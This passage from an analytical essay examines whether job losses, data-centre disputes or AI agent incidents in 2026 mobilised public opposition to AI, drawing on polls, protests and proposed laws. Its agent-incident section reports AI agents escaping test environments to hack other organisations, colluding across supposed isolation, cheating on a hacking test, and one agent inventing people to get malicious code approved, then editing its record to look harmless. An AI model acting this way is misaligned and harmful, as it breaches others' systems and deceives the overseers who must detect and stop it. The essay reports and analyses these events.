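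Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people. The gap was largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than as a helper. Interest rates would not easily explain that pattern. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still do not conclude that AI caused the gap, because it shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT. They found no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

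### The layoffs that companies blamed on AI

Layoffs are easier to see, but there have been fewer of them. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. American employers laid off about 1.6 million people in September 2026, and at that rate it takes about four days to reach 208,000.

Announced job cuts blamed on AI also came in a burst. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 in May 2026, about 40 percent of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. Anyone hoping that layoffs would turn worry into action had a good opportunity in May, but by autumn the press had fewer such cuts to report.

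Companies choose which reason to give for job cuts, so these counts could be too high or too low. In *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, Cameron reports that Kate Fortmueller, who studies labour in film and television, told Newsweek that AI often seemed to be a "convenient boogey-man" for cuts that executives wanted to make for shareholders. The counts could also miss jobs lost when a company lets a team shrink as people leave, because it has no layoffs to announce.

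Goldman's economists concluded in November that the layoff wave feared at the start of the year had not come, though they expect AI to have a larger effect after 2027. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that new claims for unemployment benefit were averaging 195,000 a week, the lowest on record. That figure is only partly reassuring, because graduates who have never had a job generally can't claim.

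By December, Goldman's Sarah Dong was calling AI's effect on the labour market "increasingly visible", though only in a few industries such as marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). But job openings rose in October, led by finance and professional services, which both do a lot of the office work that AI threatens (Irwin, 2026, *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*). The hiring rate, however, stayed about the same.

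None of this amounts to the rise in unemployment that Hall thought would start a backlash. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, so the public has been hearing forecasts of a much worse job market than the current one.

### Why missing jobs make a weak trigger

The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs comes from a subtraction, so nobody could name the people who would have held them. One of those people may be working in a café or taking another degree.

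When a factory closes, the workers find out on the same day, know one another, and know who owns the factory. People who were never hired share no such date or workplace, and have no obvious culprit. In Granovetter's terms, one of them might protest if a hundred others did, but she can't see the others. University campuses may be a partial exception, since each graduating class looks for work at the same time and students can compare results, but the class scatters within weeks.

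A recession could change this. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never recovered. Goldman's economists expect AI to displace workers in much the same way. Many people would then lose their jobs at once, but they could also blame the recession, and the government could tell them, as it did in the 1960s, that the answer was more spending.

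### What workers did

Most of the workers who took action over AI in 2026 had jobs and a union to bargain with their employer. In April, staff at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, held a 24-hour strike over AI, layoffs and pay. Poynter (2026) reports that their union has about 150 members and had been negotiating its first contract since December 2023. One ProPublica reporter said the strike happened only because the talks had gone on for so long, so it is hard to count it as a strike about AI.

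In May, members of the New York Times Guild, a union, rallied outside the newspaper's offices for stronger protections against AI, as well as affordable health care, hybrid work and higher pay, according to *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026).

The largest of these actions was in Australia. Thousands of staff at the University of Sydney walked out for 24 hours in September over AI and job security, and hundreds stood on picket lines, according to AInauten News' *‘We have had enough’* (2026). The strike was sizeable for one university but small compared with the port strike of 2024, and neither the journalists nor the university staff stayed out for more than a day. All three groups also had other demands, so nobody can say how many people would have taken part over AI alone.

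UNITE HERE Local 34, which represents nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University, took up the harder problem of missing jobs. In October it published a report on what it calls "passive automation", in which the university brings in AI and the workforce shrinks without mass layoffs (Deminne, 2026, *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs*). A union is well placed to notice this because it knows how many members it used to have. It can count the missing jobs and link them to a workplace and an employer, but most of the young people in the payroll study have nobody to do that for them.

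American technology workers have also begun to speak out and join unions. *US tech workers push back against AI and Big Tech*, on the German worker representation website Mitbestimmungsportal, describes this as the next stage of a backlash that began with data centres.

### From a township board to the midterms

In September 2025, four of the five board members of Saline Township, a rural community near Detroit, voted against a $7 billion data centre that OpenAI, Oracle and a developer wanted to build on 575 acres. Residents feared that their electricity bills would jump, although OpenAI had promised to supply the site's power itself, according to Lord (2026), in *AI Data Centers Top of Mind for Voters as Midterms Approach*.

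Similar disputes broke out across the country over the following year. In May 2026, demonstrators gathered at the Utah state capitol to oppose a data centre in Box Elder County. A woman in Minnesota said "We're afraid for our lives" in a clip shown in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. In Virginia, a crowd cheered a man who said they did not want a data centre in their county. New York adopted a one-year pause in July. By late August, the opposition had disrupted the plans of some of the world's richest companies, and President Trump had defended the industry (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*).

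Mathis (2026) noted in *Will data center backlash decide the midterms?* that opponents of data centres came from both parties. Politicians from both parties tried to win them over. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium on construction (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes how two governors changed course. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat who had courted the industry for years, imposed new rules on it in August. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had once called his state "the epicenter of AI development", proposed restricting data centres in rural areas and ending tax incentives. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had been calling Texas the "wild west of data centers".

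Hinojosa won in November. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown also won, after spending millions of dollars on advertisements that called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers".

Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, the most ever at one time, according to the lobbying firm Duane Morris (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*). J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 40 that went against development. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned all data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Other towns had held six votes on data centres earlier in the year, and some of the disputes had led to recall elections, in which voters decide whether to remove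 an official before the term ends.

The score of 40 to 1 overstates how united the country is. A measure usually reaches the ballot because people in that town are already upset. But opposition is common elsewhere too. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

The candidates' victories are weaker evidence. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, reports a Newsweek analysis which found that the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress that night, and in a wave like that any position more common among Republicans will look like a losing one. A comparison between Republicans who backed data centres and Republicans in similar districts who didn't would be stronger evidence.

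After the election, Turner Lee and West wrote in the Brookings Institution's *How the 2026 midterms could reshape data center policy* that the results "may lead to more policy shifts" on data centres and the technology sector in general. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at J.P. Morgan, wrote that "the AI buildout was on the ballot this year, and it lost". She added that efforts to slow construction before the election had either been temporary or "struggled to advance", so the campaigners had won few lasting restrictions despite their success at the polls.

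### The reasons people give

In two national polls in March 2026, most respondents opposed building data centres locally, with 71 percent against in Gallup's poll and 65 percent in Quinnipiac's. Opponents in the Quinnipiac poll mainly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them*.

A Politico poll from about a month earlier looks quite different at first. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 37 percent would support a data centre in their area and only 28 percent would oppose it. About a third took neither side, and some of them might have said no if pressed for an answer. The more useful result is that support fell to 23 percent if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50.

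Politico also asked people what concerned them most as AI improves. Higher electricity costs came first with 29 percent, followed by blackouts with 24 percent and job loss with 21 percent. Together, the two concerns about power drew more than twice as many people as job loss. Many people may still have worried about jobs, because the question asked for only one top concern, and the survey's questions about data centres may have put electricity in their minds. The poll also came before the layoffs in May. Still, most Americans get an electricity bill and can compare it with last year's.

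Opinion has also moved quickly in Wisconsin, where the share of voters who thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 55 percent in October 2025 to 69 percent in March 2026 and 76 percent in a later poll that year. According to Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms. Just look at Texas*, 10 percent of voters in that last poll put data centres among their top two issues. In *The Argument*'s national poll of voters, 6 percent put AI among their top two. Comparing a state poll with a national one is loose, but it hints that some voters care more about data centres than about AI.

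### Why data centres worked as a trigger

A proposed data centre is easier to organise against than job losses because it has an address, a company behind it and a date when the council will vote. Opponents can put up signs that their neighbours will see, and a few dozen people can fill a township hall, so someone who would never join a national march can quickly find out whether others share her opposition. The council can also reject the project, so a planning vote is a rare chance for ordinary people to influence what AI companies do.

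Existing organizations helped the revolt. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, points out that Black environmental organizers had been fighting data centres over pollution and utility costs for years before the midterms. They were already organized, as West German anti-nuclear campaigners were before Chernobyl.

The campaigns could also set some workers against others. Goldman estimates that construction connected with data centres employed 319,000 more people than the usual trend would predict. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, but an electrician with two years of work on a data centre has a clear reason to want it built. A union movement against AI would have to represent both that electrician and a graduate who can't find an office job and may only suspect why.

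### Ordinary local opposition, or anger at AI

One explanation is that people dislike large, noisy buildings near their homes, especially ones that raise their bills. They have opposed airports, motorways and power stations for similar reasons. This explanation fits what they tell pollsters and the drop in support with a $5 increase in the Politico poll. It also fits the ballot measures, since a town that bans data centres can still use AI that runs on computers elsewhere.

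The other explanation is that people were already angry about AI and data centres gave them a local target. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* treats the dispute as a fight over whether the public or a few private companies will control AI. Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms* describes politicians in both parties who combined anger about electricity rates with fear of AI and resentment of large technology companies.

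People's stated reasons for opposing a data centre don't show whether they are objecting to AI. A planning board generally has to consider noise, water and traffic, and it can't reject a building because AI might replace workers. Someone whose real objection is to AI therefore has a good reason to talk about noise. Conversely, a homeowner worried about the value of her house may criticise tech billionaires because that gets more applause. Tran (2026) argues in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* that some of the fears people state are exaggerated, but people who overestimate the effect on water may still be worried about water rather than AI.

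Better evidence would come from situations where the two explanations predict different things.

| Test | If people object to the building | If people are also angry about AI |
|---|---|---|
| A survey describes the same data centre with and without mentioning AI | Equal opposition | More opposition when it mentions AI |
| The developer pays for its own power and water | Opposition mostly disappears | Much of it remains |
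| Researchers compare votes within a county | Most opposition near the site | Strong opposition farther away too, especially among people whose jobs AI could do |
| The company cancels the project | Campaigners stop | Some move on to other demands about AI |

There is little evidence on these so far. In Saline Township, OpenAI's promise to supply its own power didn't satisfy residents, but they may not have believed it. The Ohio poll shows that opposition extends well beyond the neighbours of any one site, but it could still be about electricity bills. A family 50 miles away will never hear the cooling fans, but it may well pay more for power because it shares the same grid. The comparison within a county would work better for projects where the main complaint is noise or local water.

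The speed of the change is better evidence of wider anger. Data centres were already common when Wisconsin voters turned against them, and it's unlikely that a fifth of the state got one nearby within a year. But electricity prices and heavy news coverage could explain much of the shift, and some of the anger may be about public subsidies rather than AI. Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, said that rural Texans had noticed that the people closing their schools for lack of money were giving billions to data centres (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Texas's tax break for data centres is on course to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

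Each explanation is probably true of different people, and the evidence for the local one is more direct. Data centres have already moved more people to act than either job loss or loss of control, which makes them a third trigger. But very few of the public demands have been about jobs or keeping AI under control. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists job creation among the public's concerns, though that seems to refer to how few people a finished data centre employs.

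The towns that won in November will soon provide the last test in the table. Piqua and Urbana have banned data centres, so campaigners there no longer have one to oppose. If some of them go to the state capitol next year to ask for rules on AI in hiring, or on what companies must do before releasing a new model, the data centre fight will have led them to a larger cause. If they return only to oppose another development, such as a warehouse, it will have been a dispute about land and electricity.

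## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how the public responded

In the summer of 2026, while towns were fighting data centres, AI companies began to admit that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers. AI agents carry out tasks on a computer by themselves instead of only answering questions. If a warning shot can make people act on a fear of losing control, some sign of it should have appeared by the end of the year. These incidents are only a partial test, because nobody died and most people would have known about them only from the news.

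### What happened, and when people heard about it

On 21 July OpenAI announced that one of its systems had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week earlier and already suspected an AI agent. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the admissions that followed. Anthropic checked more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organizations. Meta reported a similar case in August, and in September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

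On 24 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The portal held totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the breach.

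Months often passed before the public heard about an incident.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over an old German-language wiki | May | Early September |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July | 21 July |
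| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October |

These disclosures came out one at a time over nearly three months, unlike Yudkowsky's fire alarm, which everyone hears at once. Several were easy to miss. The slow release may still have helped campaigners, since it kept bringing the subject back into the news.

Reports of smaller incidents also rose. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has UK government funding, recorded more than 300 in July, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Some of the increase may have come from people who had just read about Hugging Face and reported things they would previously have ignored.

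### Whether the agents went rogue

Many headlines called the agents "rogue". In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody objects to the word because it treats software like a person and hides more important issues. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him. METR, a research group that evaluates the risks of AI models, found that about 700 agents had worked together on the attack. They were trying to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. That is alarming, but agents could do it without wanting to be free. Ortutay notes that critics of the industry blame many of the incidents on the companies' own poor security.

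The choice of word affects whom people blame and what they ask for. People who hear that a machine rebelled may want companies to stop building such machines, while those who hear that a company failed to secure its system will probably want better security, which the industry can promise without slowing down. Cappelen and colleagues expected the second reaction to be a problem for anyone hoping that an accident would lead to a ban.

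But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not what they did next. METR found that some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to message one another. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade a real volunteer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

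Loss of control doesn't depend on a machine's motives. The agents clearly acted against the wishes of the people responsible for them. It is more debatable whether those people could reliably stop them. The companies could pause their tests once they knew what was happening, but they sometimes took a long time to find out. Moody doesn't think the incidents were harmless either, and his article also describes researchers' calls for a slowdown.

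### The warnings in September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

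Within days Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. His most widely noted proposal, described in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI agreed to admit the evaluators. Amodei also wanted democratic governments to help the companies coordinate, and eventually to seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

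Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the general idea of a slowdown but wrote that progress would remain rapid, only slower than it could be. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and President Trump opposed a coordinated slowdown. Trump said it would give China an advantage.

Later that month OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It did so during an internal review, after its researchers had raised concerns. Public pressure may have contributed, but no large crowds had marched on OpenAI. Frightened insiders can act without waiting for a mass movement, as with the government restrictions that Cappelen and colleagues imagine.

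### Opinion before and after

The September Quinnipiac University Poll seems to show a frightened public. In it, 73 percent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down. On the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down and another 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, a total of 77 percent.

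Quinnipiac didn't ask matching questions in March, so these numbers can't show that anything changed. It did ask in both polls whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March 55 percent expected more harm, and in September 53 percent did, a difference well within the margin of error. The share expecting more good was 34 percent both times.

Opinion on this question can change. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of people expecting more harm rose by 11 points in the year before the incidents, from 44 percent in April 2025, and then stopped rising. But the question is a poor test of whether the incidents served as a warning, because it is about people's daily lives. An attack on Hugging Face doesn't affect most people's daily lives, and someone could become much more afraid of a catastrophe in 2035 without changing her answer.

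Questions about extinction would be a better test, but each pollster worded them differently. The first two polls in the table were taken before the incidents and the last two after.

| Poll | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | AI is likely to destroy humanity someday | 53% |
| *The Argument* | May to June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
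| Politico | September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

These polls are too different to show how much fear of extinction rose over the summer. Comparing the 27 percent that Jain reported with Quinnipiac's 73 percent suggests that it nearly tripled, while comparing Yahoo/YouGov with Politico suggests a rise of only 10 points. The two earlier polls differ by 26 points even though no large incident came between them, so wording and sampling can easily produce gaps as big as those a journalist might attribute to the incidents.

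Majorities also favored slowing AI down before the incidents. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026) cites an August 2023 poll in which 72 percent of voters preferred to slow development and a March 2026 poll in which 66 percent of Americans thought it needed to slow down. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, so it had a reason to pick polls with high numbers, but *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a similar result from AP-NORC's October poll, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. The polls asked different questions, but their results show no sign of a surge.

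### What the September polls add

The polls show what people thought while the subject was all over the news, even if they can't show a change. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results of the Politico poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September. Seventeen percent thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026) in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

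"Terrified" is too strong a word for most of these people, because the question was about what AI could do, and someone who calls that risk moderate may not feel afraid. When Politico asked what should happen next, 48 percent said AI was already good enough and companies should pause development, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. So at least 15 percent of respondents saw a moderate risk or worse but did not choose a pause.

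Harris and Trump voters differed less over the risk than over whether to pause development. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70 percent saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters, although Trump himself has played down the danger. A pause was favored by 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters. Still, slightly more Trump voters wanted a pause than wanted development to continue, which 40 percent chose.

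About half of the respondents thought AI leaders believed their own warnings, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. A person can think Amodei is sincere and still not trust him to run the company safely. His warning is a good reason to distrust him, since he is in effect admitting that the companies can't manage the danger alone.

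Another Quinnipiac question gives less support to the idea that loss of control will mobilize people. After two months of stories about agents, 52 percent of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they worried more about autonomous agents doing so. Even fewer might have chosen agents in June, but the more familiar fear of criminals, terrorists and governments was still more common. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development but not stop it.

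*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers University survey, found that 30 percent of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19 percent in late 2024. Half were worried, as were 48 percent of daily users. Angry people may be more likely to protest than worried ones, but the increase in anger covers nearly two years, including the fights over data centres and the layoffs in May. Only the last few weeks came after the Hugging Face announcement.

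### Incidents, warnings or news coverage

If fear did rise over the summer, the cause could have been the incidents themselves, the insiders who told people to worry, or the amount of news. The polls can't separate these. Politico's interviews began five days after Coxon's posts and just after Amodei's essay, so its respondents had been exposed to all three.

The Hugging Face attack became public seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so a pollster could have helped separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings by asking the same question in early July, August and mid-September. The results would have suggested that the incidents moved opinion if it had jumped by August, or that the warnings did if it jumped only in September. The Rutgers survey took place in the right month, but its published comparison is with 2024, not with earlier months of 2026.

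Engagious comes closest to separating the causes, because its script worked better after the Hugging Face attack replaced the executives' warnings in it. But the script also changed in other ways, and the July warnings were general. In September the executives asked for a slowdown that could cost their own companies money, which people may find more believable.

Most of the August participants had not heard about the attack until Engagious told them, which suggests that an incident has little effect without news coverage. Coxon's posts reached a huge audience without any new incident. The warnings may therefore have mattered most because they drew public attention to attacks that companies had already admitted.

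It may be impossible to say exactly how much each cause contributed. *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down* (Ruwitch and Martínez, 2026) links the executives' change of tone to the incidents and the resignation. If the incidents helped to produce the warnings, and the warnings produced the coverage, then without the incidents there would have been much less of both. An experiment could still measure the direct effects by giving some people an account of an incident, others an executive's warning, others both, and a control group neither.

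Comparing Australia with New Zealand could offer another test. Australia's prime minister told the country that an AI agent had broken into a government health portal. New Zealanders had heard the same American warnings, but their country had no breach of its own. If Australians became more worried than New Zealanders after 24 September, the cause was probably a local incident, or at least a local politician talking about one.

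### How many people turned out

On 17 September, the day after the Politico results came out, protesters held a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference in San Francisco. About two dozen people came, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). If Politico's poll is right, well over 100 million American adults wanted a pause that week. One rally on a Thursday morning is not a fair measure of all of them, but the organizers had very good timing and were in a city full of people who work on AI.

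A larger effort followed on 20 October, when a campaign called Irreplaceable organized a national walkout to "freeze AI". Activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters and wanted Congress to regulate the technology (KQED, 2026, *‘Freeze AI Now’*). The slogan and the choice of allies both recall the nuclear freeze movement. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists partners including the union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Women's March, along with groups that campaign mainly on AI safety.

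These organizations already have members they can call on, as the churches did in the 1980s. Their involvement also makes the results harder to interpret. A nurse who walked out might have been thinking of her patients, her job or human extinction, and we can't know which without asking her. A coalition like this may be the most practical way to draw a large crowd, but we can't tell from its turnout whether fear of losing control of AI would have drawn one alone.

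The clearest protest about loss of control came on 21 November, when PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, drew around 1,000 people to a rally for a moratorium (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). A crowd of about the same size rallied in Harrisburg after Three Mile Island, but that rally took place 11 days after the accident began and mostly drew people from one region, while PauseAI's came four months after the Hugging Face announcement.

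The difference between two dozen people in September and 1,000 in November doesn't establish that the movement was growing, because different groups organized the two events and PauseAI may simply be better at organizing. Showing growth would require comparing the same kind of rally, held by the same group, before and after the incidents. Even then, some of the extra people would have to be new to the cause to show that the incidents had mobilized anyone.

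People can also act without joining a crowd. Someone alarmed in September could have joined a campaign group, donated to one or called their member of Congress. Campaign groups and congressional offices could count new members, donations and calls by week. A rise in late July would suggest that people were responding to the incidents, while a rise that began on 8 September would suggest that they were responding to Coxon. First-time donors would be the most useful group to count.

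The most extreme act of the year against an AI leader was an attack on Sam Altman, which AI safety groups condemned. Whatever the attacker's motives, the attack is not evidence that the public was mobilizing, because one person can be violent even when nobody else is ready to act. It could also have made other people less willing to get involved. A parent considering her first rally might stay at home if she thought her neighbours would associate her with the attacker.

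### Whether attention lasted into November

Activists had not lost interest in AI, since PauseAI's rally came in late November and another march followed in London on 5 December. The evidence on voters is less clear. In the midterms they voted mainly on the economy and the state of democracy, and where AI did affect a local vote, it was usually through data centres. AP-NORC's October poll and *The Argument*'s June poll measured priorities too differently to show whether AI had become more important to voters. Repeating *The Argument*'s question in the same form would show whether AI became more important to them over the autumn or whether only their stated concern rose.

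AI companies were still disclosing old incidents in October, which could have revived public concern, as the official report on Three Mile Island did. But one October disclosure involved a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which their website had marked as spam. People who hear a string of such minor stories may conclude that AI incidents rarely have serious consequences.

Hundreds of people joined the London march, which the climate group Extinction Rebellion organized with Pull The Plug UK. The marchers wanted controls on AI and, on environmental grounds, a halt to the expansion of data centres. According to Mills, giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the march. Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September and Zuckerberg had opposed one, so the marchers apparently didn't choose their targets based on their views about the pace of AI. They may have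 been at least as angry about the power of technology billionaires as about agents that escape from their tests.

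## What each trigger would mean for safety policy

The London marchers wanted controls on AI and a halt to new data centres, and a government could grant either without the other. A law can make frontier development slower or safer by reducing the revenue AI companies expect, limiting their computing power, or restricting what they may train, use or release. Most demands about jobs would affect frontier development through revenue, if at all, whereas most demands about loss of control apply directly to training and release.

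| Demand | Usual motive | Route to slower or safer development | Where the route breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on replacing workers | Job loss | Less revenue | Developers can still use the model themselves |
| Reporting of AI layoffs | Job loss | None directly | Misses jobs that employers never offer |
| Taxes on automation | Job loss | Less revenue | Developers can sell tools that assist workers |
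| Income support | Job loss | None | Training continues as before |
| Pauses on data centres | Mostly electricity and land | Less computing power | Companies build elsewhere |
| Independent evaluation | Loss of control | Finds dangers before people are hurt | Someone must have the power to act on the results |
| Approval before release | Loss of control | Direct limit on release | May not cover tests and use inside the company |
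| Incident reporting | Loss of control | Earlier warning | The company has to notice the incident |
| Coordinated slowdown | Loss of control | Direct limit on training | Rivals may not join |

### Laws about jobs

Hall used AI coding agents to collect the AI bills that state legislators had proposed or passed over three years. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, the labour bills were modest. Most limited how employers could use AI to monitor workers or automate decisions such as hiring and firing. In May 2026, he knew of no state or federal bill that took populist action against mass displacement. An employer could probably obey most of these labour bills and still replace a whole department with AI, as long as a manager made the decision.

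Unemployment had not risen much when Hall gathered his collection, so it can't show what legislators would do after a wave of job losses. He expects voters would then demand bans on AI in particular sectors, a rule that workers must consent to automation, taxes about ten times higher than any the AI companies have proposed, and probably some intervention against the largest companies.

Such laws would affect frontier development mainly by making AI less profitable. If Congress barred firms from replacing accountants with AI, developers would lose those sales, and investors who had counted on them might fund smaller training runs. But developers could still use the same model internally to write code for its successor. The law would not restrict that use, which probably matters more for catastrophic risk than the model's accounting work. With fewer customers to serve, a developer might even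 have more computing power left for research.

As a side effect, a consent rule that covered AI companies' own engineers could allow them to refuse to let AI take over AI research. But many of them own shares in their employer, so they might well agree to it.

The effect of a tax depends on what the government taxes. Hall notes that OpenAI has suggested a robot tax and Anthropic a tax on computing power. A tax on replacing workers would not affect a developer that sold tools to assist them. A tax on computing would also raise the cost of training, but it might not delay more capable models by much. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year. A developer with a fixed budget that had to pay 20 percent more for computing would reach that ability about three months late, since the delay in years is log₂(1.2), or roughly 0.26. A tax that doubled the price would delay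 it by a year.

Income support would help people who lost their jobs, but developers could still train the same models on the same schedule. Some forms of income support might even make it harder to slow AI development. OpenAI has suggested a national wealth fund, paid for partly by AI companies. If the fund held shares in those companies, citizens would gain whenever the companies grew, and a politician who wanted to slow them down would be asking voters to accept smaller payments.

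The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require companies to disclose mass layoffs related to AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Disclosure wouldn't restrict companies, but it could supply the clear story about blame that Hall thinks a backlash needs. It would also miss much of the problem, because employers never offered most of the missing white-collar jobs.

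Of the measures in this group, pauses on data centres would affect frontier AI development most directly, because every frontier developer needs computers. But the local bans that voters passed in November mostly move construction to another town. A national pause would push some construction abroad, where American inspectors might have no access. Companies could also shift the computers they already own from serving customers to research. A long national pause would probably slow training eventually, but the data centre votes in Ohio were not on that question.

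### Laws about control

Lawmakers reacted quickly to the agent incidents. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) described a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The bill would also let the government order a shutdown or restrict a risky model, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Two days is very little time to write a bill, so the sponsors had probably been working on it already and used the attack as an opportunity to introduce it.

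In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). About a week later Senator Adam Schiff called for independent monitors inside AI companies. One reason he gave, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), was that researchers had lost control of colluding agents.

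By 4 December Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
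| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | The regulator could impose them |

A requirement for approval before release might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering such an attack because government evaluators would test a model before the company's own staff could use it for work. But a government test can go wrong too, as the one by the UK's AI Security Institute did.

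Incident reporting would have made a clearer difference. OpenAI executives reportedly knew that their agents had taken over a German website weeks before the public found out. A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened that delay. It would have helped less with incidents the company had not discovered. A kill switch has the same limit, because somebody has to know when to use it.

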